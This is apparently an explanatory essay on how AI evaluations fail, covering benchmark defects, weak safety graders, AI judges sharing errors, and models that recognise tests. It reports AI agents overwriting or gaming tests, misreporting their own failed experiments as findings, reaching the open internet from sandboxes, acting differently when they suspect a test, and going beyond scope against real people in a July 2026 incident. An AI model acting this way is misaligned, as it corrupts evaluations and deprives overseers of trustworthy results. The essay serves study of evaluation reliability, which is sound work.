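In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for such defects in tests of AI agents. They collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, and wrote a checklist based on known faults, software-testing practice and their own experience. They then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults it identified. In seven of the ten, an agent could pass a task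 without the ability it was meant to test, or fail despite having that ability. In seven of the ten, the graders didn't reliably determine whether the agent had done the task.

The simplest fault was in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The right response is to leave the booking alone, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on that set, so its score alone didn't show that it could handle a single booking.

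A safety test that counts only refusals gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 guards against this by also reporting results on harmless requests.

The audit measured errors of very different sizes. The table includes Zhu and colleagues' separate case study of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
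|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (cyberattacks) | The grader looks for a command without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
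| WebArena (using websites) | The graders accept padded or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome browser tasks) | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

Most of these errors inflate the agent's score. This can produce false passes in tests of usefulness, such as KernelBench, but false alarms in CVE-Bench, where a low score is reassuring.

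### Answers left within reach

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

Models do exploit weaknesses in tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search the logs of the centre's own past tests. They found cases in which an agent had obtained the solution or satisfied the grader without doing the task as intended, and people checked each case of successful cheating they reported. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

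Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. R&D World reports that excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

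Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. After improving its cheating detector, Anthropic found 11 questions on a web-search benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right.

Evaluators can also be wrong about whether a test environment is sealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. Anthropic did not discover one of the incidents, which happened in January 2026, until August.

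### SWE-bench Verified

Expert review doesn't reliably remove these faults. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source Python software, and its fixes are then run against tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 to correct an earlier version whose tests rejected some good fixes. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In most of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned.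 Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 96 of the 500 problems unsolved. Faulty tests could therefore explain most of these failures.

The benchmark also had a fault that raised scores, because its problems and solutions are public and can end up in a model's training data. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used knowledge of the software's release notes.

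OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that reject good work. Tests that accept bad work are more likely to be in problems that models usually pass. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues looked for those tests and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect fixes. Correcting for these faulty passes changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

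Rejecting good fixes also matters for safety, because OpenAI tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities. A score that is too low can be a false pass, making a model look less dangerous than it is.

### Graders that look for an apology

Many safety evaluations send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. The simplest grader is a program that searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't assist". *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses one on 520 high-risk requests. This grader counts any answer containing "sorry" as a refusal, so a model that apologised for the length of its answer and then gave dangerous instructions would pass.

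*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares a phrase detector with an AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The detector called less than 1% of the answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Claude did much better. On 185 answers that a person also labelled, the two had an agreement score of 0.86 on unsafe compliance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. (Claude was not among the models under test, which reduces the risk of a grader sharing its subject's mistakes.)

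Searching for harmful words can be even worse than searching for refusals. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that its own keyword score gave a polite refusal 30 points for harm because it contained "harmful", "illegal" and "address". A dangerous answer with none of the listed words would score 0. The measured harm can therefore go down when an attack succeeds and the model stops refusing.

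### How much harm the graders miss

Safety classifiers, which are AI models trained to label harmful text, are supposed to judge its content. But *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that some also treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, and other changes in style can mislead them too.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on 100 answers, half of them harmful. Another model rewrote the answers in different styles while keeping the meaning, and a person's labels for the new versions matched the original labels almost perfectly. When the answers read like stories, the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones (36%), up from six (12%). ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before but raised more false alarms.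 The sample is small, but the rise for HarmBench's classifier is too large to dismiss.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. One grader was HarmBench's classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models instructed to act as graders. Gao's figures imply that people considered about 270 of the answers harmful. The table's last column, calculated from the same figures, shows how dangerous the answers would have looked to someone who saw only the grader's total.

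| Grader | Harmful answers missed | Share of all answers labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 3% |

The worst grader agreed with people on 57% of the answers, only slightly more than the 55% it would have reached by labelling every answer safe.

Gao did not tune the instructions, and larger models can do much better, as Claude's result shows. HarmBench's classifier also had an advantage, because Gao used the data set that its makers had built to validate it. The same classifier missed 12% in the test by Eiras and colleagues, before they changed the style. Checking a grader only on familiar data can miss errors, somewhat as checking the Mark 14's depth recorder in still water did.

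Overall accuracy is even less informative when harm is rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people judged an answer harmful in only 146 of 5,000 decisions. The AI grader missed 76 of those, more than half, and raised 233 false alarms. It was right more than 93% of the time, but always choosing "harmless" would have been right 97% of the time. Because false alarms outnumbered misses, the grader's count of harmful cases was about twice the human count.

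### Graders that cannot see or will not judge

Some graders process only the beginning of an answer. In *SafeStart* (2026), Llama Guard 3 processes the first 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and HarmBench's classifier processes the first 512, so neither can detect harm that comes later.

*SafeStart* counts a grader's output as safe when it makes no sense, so a broken grader would give a reassuring reading, as Mars Polar Lander's miswired sensors did in 1998. Only one of Llama Guard 3's 213,816 outputs was unreadable, so the rule made no difference to the results. But that output was the letter "m" followed by "unsafe", which suggests that counting it as safe was a false pass.

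A grader may also refuse to grade some answers. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, reports that one AI grader's built-in safety filter disproportionately blocked it from judging bad answers. If evaluators leave out those answers, the tested model looks better than it is.

### Safe answers marked as harmful

Graders also often score passes as failures. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out that a phrase detector can count the refusal "I think it's illegal to do so" as a successful attack, because the phrase isn't on the usual list of refusals. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 AI graders wrongly flagged from 3% to 90% of harmless chats between people and AI companions, depending on the grader.

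In the largest study of false alarms, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues attacked four models with harmful requests, used one grader to pick out the answers that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. Attacks that produce many answers and keep the one a grader scores as most harmful can therefore seem more successful than they are.

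This is good evidence that published attack success rates are often too high, but it doesn't show how much harm graders miss, because nobody labelled the answers that the first grader had passed. The coin-toss result also comes only from answers that one grader had already flagged, which are probably harder to judge than most.

Tests for more complicated misbehaviour can also be unfair to models. Scheming evaluations test whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes an AISI report that criticises many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses. Without a proper comparison, evaluators can mistake an innocent error for scheming.

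Graders therefore err in both directions. Phrase detectors and the small general-purpose graders in Gao's test mostly err by missing harm, while HarmBench's classifier flagged too many of the same answers as harmful. In *UDHRBench*, three of the four graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite. A developer who can choose the grader can get a better score without changing the model.

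### Corrected results

Anthropic has publicly corrected one of its own safety assessments. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. The company later found that it had been running chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters. It raised its February rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this gap increased the real-world risk, but concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That conclusion seems right, since the original report had not considered the gap at all.

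METR found that its statistical method for estimating time horizons mistakenly included an extra term that pulled the results away from the best fit to the data. Removing the term in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, as METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* points to another possible mistake, a mislabeled chart in an Anthropic system card. The chart gives Claude Mythos Preview the highest "dishonesty rate", 80%, but its title and context suggest that it shows honesty. The mistake is unconfirmed, but it would mean that the model had the best result rather than the worst.

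### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A benchmark with sound tasks and a perfect grader can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They searched 46,114 papers for keywords, screened the results with an AI model and then by hand, and had 29 experts answer a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

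About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" cover. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

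A valid test can become misleading when its questions are reused in an AI benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on those questions may still struggle with larger numbers, and a high score for "mathematical reasoning" would hide that.

As a check on validity, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends testing whether benchmarks for the same ability give similar results and agree less with tests of other abilities. Agreement is weaker evidence when the benchmarks share questions, and Bean and colleagues found that 7.7% of the benchmarks they studied took their tasks entirely from another benchmark.

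Developers can also make the tasks more like real use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the last reply. This avoids guessing what users will ask, but OpenAI acknowledges that usage changes over time and that its full range is difficult to recreate. An automatic grader labels the replies, so the result still depends on how much harm it misses.

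## AI graders that make the same mistakes as the models they grade

Evaluators often choose a grader from a different company than the model under test, hoping that the two won't make the same mistakes. This is sensible, but it helps less than they might expect, because when two AI models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, even if different companies built them.

### Why AI models grade other models

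Researchers use AI graders mainly because there are too many answers for people to grade. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, for a total of about three million verdicts. At a minute per verdict, one person working full time would need about 25 years.

Some outputs are also too long for anyone to read in full, such as the log of an agent that has worked for hours. And as models improve, fewer people can spot their mistakes.

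Careful human grading still finds things that an AI model misses. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which takes more effort than most standard benchmarks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own test had caused them.

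An AI grader can make the same mistakes as the model it grades for several reasons. Both probably learned from much of the same public text, so both can pick up mistakes that are common in it. They may also have been built from the same base model, since developers often build several models from one. Developers also finish training in similar ways, and some train new models on older models' answers, which can pass on the older models' mistakes.

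### Agreement beyond chance

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are usually right. To find out whether they share mistakes, evaluators have to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get 80 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about four. With three wrong options to choose from, they would pick the same one about a third of the time. The expected agreement is therefore

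0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653

Now suppose both are in fact right on 72 questions and wrong on 12, and that they give the same wrong answer to eight of those 12. They agree on 80 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), compares the excess with the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

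A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. A value of 1 means they always agree.

If the second model graded the first by comparing answers with its own, it would pass eight of the 20 wrong answers. An independent grader with the same accuracy would pass one or two. The second model would also reject eight right answers, so the first model's total would still be 80, the correct score. Anyone who checked only the total would miss all 16 grading errors.

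The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Otherwise, two models that gave an option 49% and 51% could count as disagreeing, though they are nearly identical. The two parts of the formula become

observed = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer, and n is the number of options in a question.

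### Graders favour models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether graders favor models similar to themselves. They asked models hard questions from 14 subjects, each in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes matched the grader's. The grader then marked each free-text answer right or wrong without an answer key.

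Models that were more similar to the grader got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble an accurate grader. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the grader. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet on the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen2.5 model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

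The researchers also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, sorted into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they measured how similar each model was to models from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests training methods play a part.

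Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. To prove that similarity itself raises the scores, they would have to make a model less similar to its grader without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones they tested, so the trend may have changed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure and also found that the best models had the most similar errors. It counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

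On the larger leaderboard, two models matched about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On the smaller one, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, and better models will do so more often. Key mistakes can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more, but they could make the link between agreement and accuracy look stronger than it is.

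It is hard to choose an unrelated grader. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

They also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. An older model grading a newer, better one this way will therefore tend to underrate it. In a test for dangerous abilities, that could let a dangerous model pass as safe.

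### Models that prefer their own answers

This bias should be strongest when a model grades its own answers, since it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study of AI-written summaries, reported that AI graders recognized their own summaries and favoured them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in graders that handle images as well as text. Every grader favoured its own output to some extent, though GPT-4o did so relatively little.

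A model may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a grader ranks its own medical answer with how outside graders rank the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did.

Hiding the models' names from the graders made little difference, and the bias was slightly smaller when the names were shown. The graders seem to favor answers like their own with or without names, so anonymous grading, the usual safeguard with human graders, won't solve the problem.

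Developers can make the problem worse by also using an AI grader in training, because the new model learns to give answers the grader rates highly, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but such training would be expected to have that effect. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

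### Nine graders worth two votes

One remedy is to use several graders from different developers and take a majority vote. According to *JuryProbe* (2026), Verga and colleagues argued in 2024 for replacing one expensive grader with a panel of smaller, varied ones. As with separately written programs, the benefit depends on how often the graders make mistakes on the same cases.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label was used as the right answer.

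Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes. If k graders have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an endless supply of graders would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions and simulated how each panel would have done if its members' errors were independent.

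| Task | Best single grader | Panel of nine | Panel if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single grader beat the panel on three of the four sets and nearly tied with it on the fourth. In the main test, all nine graders gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. If the graders' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

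Choosing graders from different companies hardly helped. The three pairs of graders with the most similar errors each came from two different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Removing Gemini made the panel slightly more accurate.

The simulation accounted for differences in question difficulty, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. A question can be easy for people and hard for every model, so difficulty may explain more of the overlap than the 7% Kohli attributes to it in the main test. That wouldn't make the panel more useful, because the graders would still make mistakes on the same questions.

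A panel does better on average than a single grader picked at random. In the main test, the panel scored 72%, while the nine graders averaged 67.5%. An evaluator needs some questions with known answers to find out which grader is best.

Graders can also make the same mistakes because they follow the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models' verdicts on 84 cases that one grader had confidently got wrong. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts (87%), when about 121 repeats were expected. The paper suggests that a scoring rule's wording may point so clearly to one answer that every model gives it, even in cases where people decided differently. Adding graders that read the same rule would not fix these shared errors.

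*JuryProbe* proposes checking a factual claim against evidence, instead of relying on a panel's approval, when the graders are likely to share errors on that kind of claim.

### People share mistakes too

AI graders can agree closely with people. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early research reported high agreement, along with biases towards longer answers and answers in certain positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to a person's verdicts on unsafe answers in the comparison with phrase detectors, and Kohli's best grader was right on 95.5% of the RewardBench questions. Goel and colleagues found that the marks given by more capable graders depended more on accuracy. Better models therefore seem to make better graders, though some bias remains.

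AI graders do worse on questions of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

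The researchers' own agreement was an estimated 77%, even after they discussed their differences and the benchmark's makers kept only the choices made with strong confidence. Human graders are an imperfect standard, and they share some of the models' biases. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes favour longer texts too, and that recruiters prefer candidates who resemble them.

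Kohli estimated that ten people's labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. People therefore share some mistakes, but far fewer than the models do. The comparison favors people, though, because whatever answer most of them chose was counted as correct. If most people misread a sentence, a model that read it correctly was marked wrong.

Adding a person to a panel of more accurate AI graders can still be worthwhile because the person may make different mistakes, just as a crude independent test can catch errors that repeating a precise test would miss. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models would recover much of the independence that panels of models lack.

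## Models that recognise they are being tested

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas Hubble's mirror had the same shape whether or not anyone was measuring it. The model receives its test as text, which may contain signs that it is a test. If the model changes its behaviour in response to those signs, the result can be misleading even when the tasks, the environment and the grader are all sound.

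### Volkswagen's diesel software

The closest engineering precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars. American regulators certify emissions in a laboratory, where the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, publishing the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty analysers probably didn't cause the high readings. Both Volkswagens had passed the roller test in a California state laboratory.

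On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained the difference in a notice of violation to Volkswagen, covering about 482,000 cars. The cars' software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted what the software did only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

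The laboratory's instruments were accurate and the cars really were clean on the rollers, so recalibrating the analysers or repeating the test would have produced another pass. As with the simulators that replaced Ariane 5's inertial units, the reading was correct, but the test conditions left out what mattered in use.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch deliberately, and an investigator could look for it in the code. A language model could acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. A model may be fragile, so that the peculiar style of test questions changes its answers. Or it may use that style as a clue that it is being tested, and strategically pursue one aim under test and another elsewhere. Evaluators who see only the model's behaviour in the test can't tell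 which is happening.

The evidence that a model can recognise a test is much stronger than the evidence that it behaves differently as a result. People often confuse these two claims with each other and with a third, that the model says it is being tested.

### Telling a test from real use

In 2024 Claude 3 Opus, asked to find a sentence hidden in a long text, wrote that someone might have "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models which were which.

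The score used, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, while people reached 0.92. Scores were higher for transcripts of agents at work, up to 0.95.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger open models detect tests better than smaller ones.

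These scores may look too low to matter, but a model that wanted to misbehave unseen would not need to sort every conversation correctly. It could act only when it was nearly certain that nobody was testing it. Suppose it mistakes just one test in 100 for real use, and that its ratings of tests and of real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of A, the share of real conversations it could safely pick out is

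Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(0.99))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AUROC | Real conversations it could pick out |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.83 | 16% |
| 0.89 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 50% |

So at 0.95, the best score on agent transcripts, such a model could misbehave in half of its real work but in only 1% of its tests. The model in this calculation is hypothetical, and the scores come from models that researchers had asked to look for tests. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

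The scores also depend on which question researchers ask. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it classed at most 5% as tests, but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it classed more than 89% as tests. They therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. They also found that every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other companies' models. Mixing sources carelessly can therefore change the ranking.

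Even so, there is strong evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. Different groups have found this ability in many models. The remaining doubt is mostly about how well it works on a company's private traffic, since the transcripts of real use came from public collections.

### Saying so

The easiest way to find out whether a model has noticed a test is to read its reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of some scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

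A model that says nothing may still have noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with what went on inside them. To find an internal sign of awareness, they used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity. This gave them a direction, a pattern of activity that they could look for in other prompts. At the best layer of each model, it separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. (Some of that may reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like chats.)

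Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model, and at most 0.2% of any model's answers explicitly showed awareness of being tested. The internal signal also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to comment on being tested. For four of the six models, its correlation with these comments was no better than that of a random direction.

Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of being tested in its own models. *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic thought this model voiced awareness more often than its predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite.

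Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives a minimum for how often it recognises a test. Even that minimum can be high enough to stop an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Acting on it

To learn whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, developers find a direction like the one Heidari and colleagues used and rerun the test while suppressing it. If the model behaves worse, its awareness was probably making it look better. But strong interference can damage a model in other ways. When Heidari and colleagues pushed along their direction, one model began returning empty answers at some settings.

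Anthropic has published several such experiments. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz agreed that awareness wasn't distorting the results much, but added "Yet." *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same outside summary, describes the results for Mythos Preview. Suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more sharply than it had in earlier models.

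There is a reasonable case that a model's awareness of being tested often has little effect on its behaviour. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that this awareness "has so far shown only modest behavioral effects", although the model voiced it much more often than earlier models did.

In a November 2026 experiment, telling Claude models that they were being tested barely changed how often one model cheated but sharply reduced cheating in its successor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave both models a programming environment in which they could cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 went from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work "very tentative"; it took a couple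 of days and used one environment and an unusually blunt hint. But a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to put down to chance, and an evaluator who saw only the 7% would badly underestimate how much the model cheats without the hint.

Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its investigators judged that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a transcript would count towards the 43% whether suspecting a test led the model to double-check its arithmetic or to decide not to lie.

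Experiments have shown that awareness of being tested can change how some models behave. The size of the effect varies between models and kinds of behaviour, and it was usually modest until the most recent models. Experiments that suppress this awareness may understate the effect, because researchers can suppress only the signs of awareness they have found.

### The UK test incident of July 2026

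During a routine test in July 2026, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of the exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and safety filters were off, as was standard practice there at the time. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

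AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

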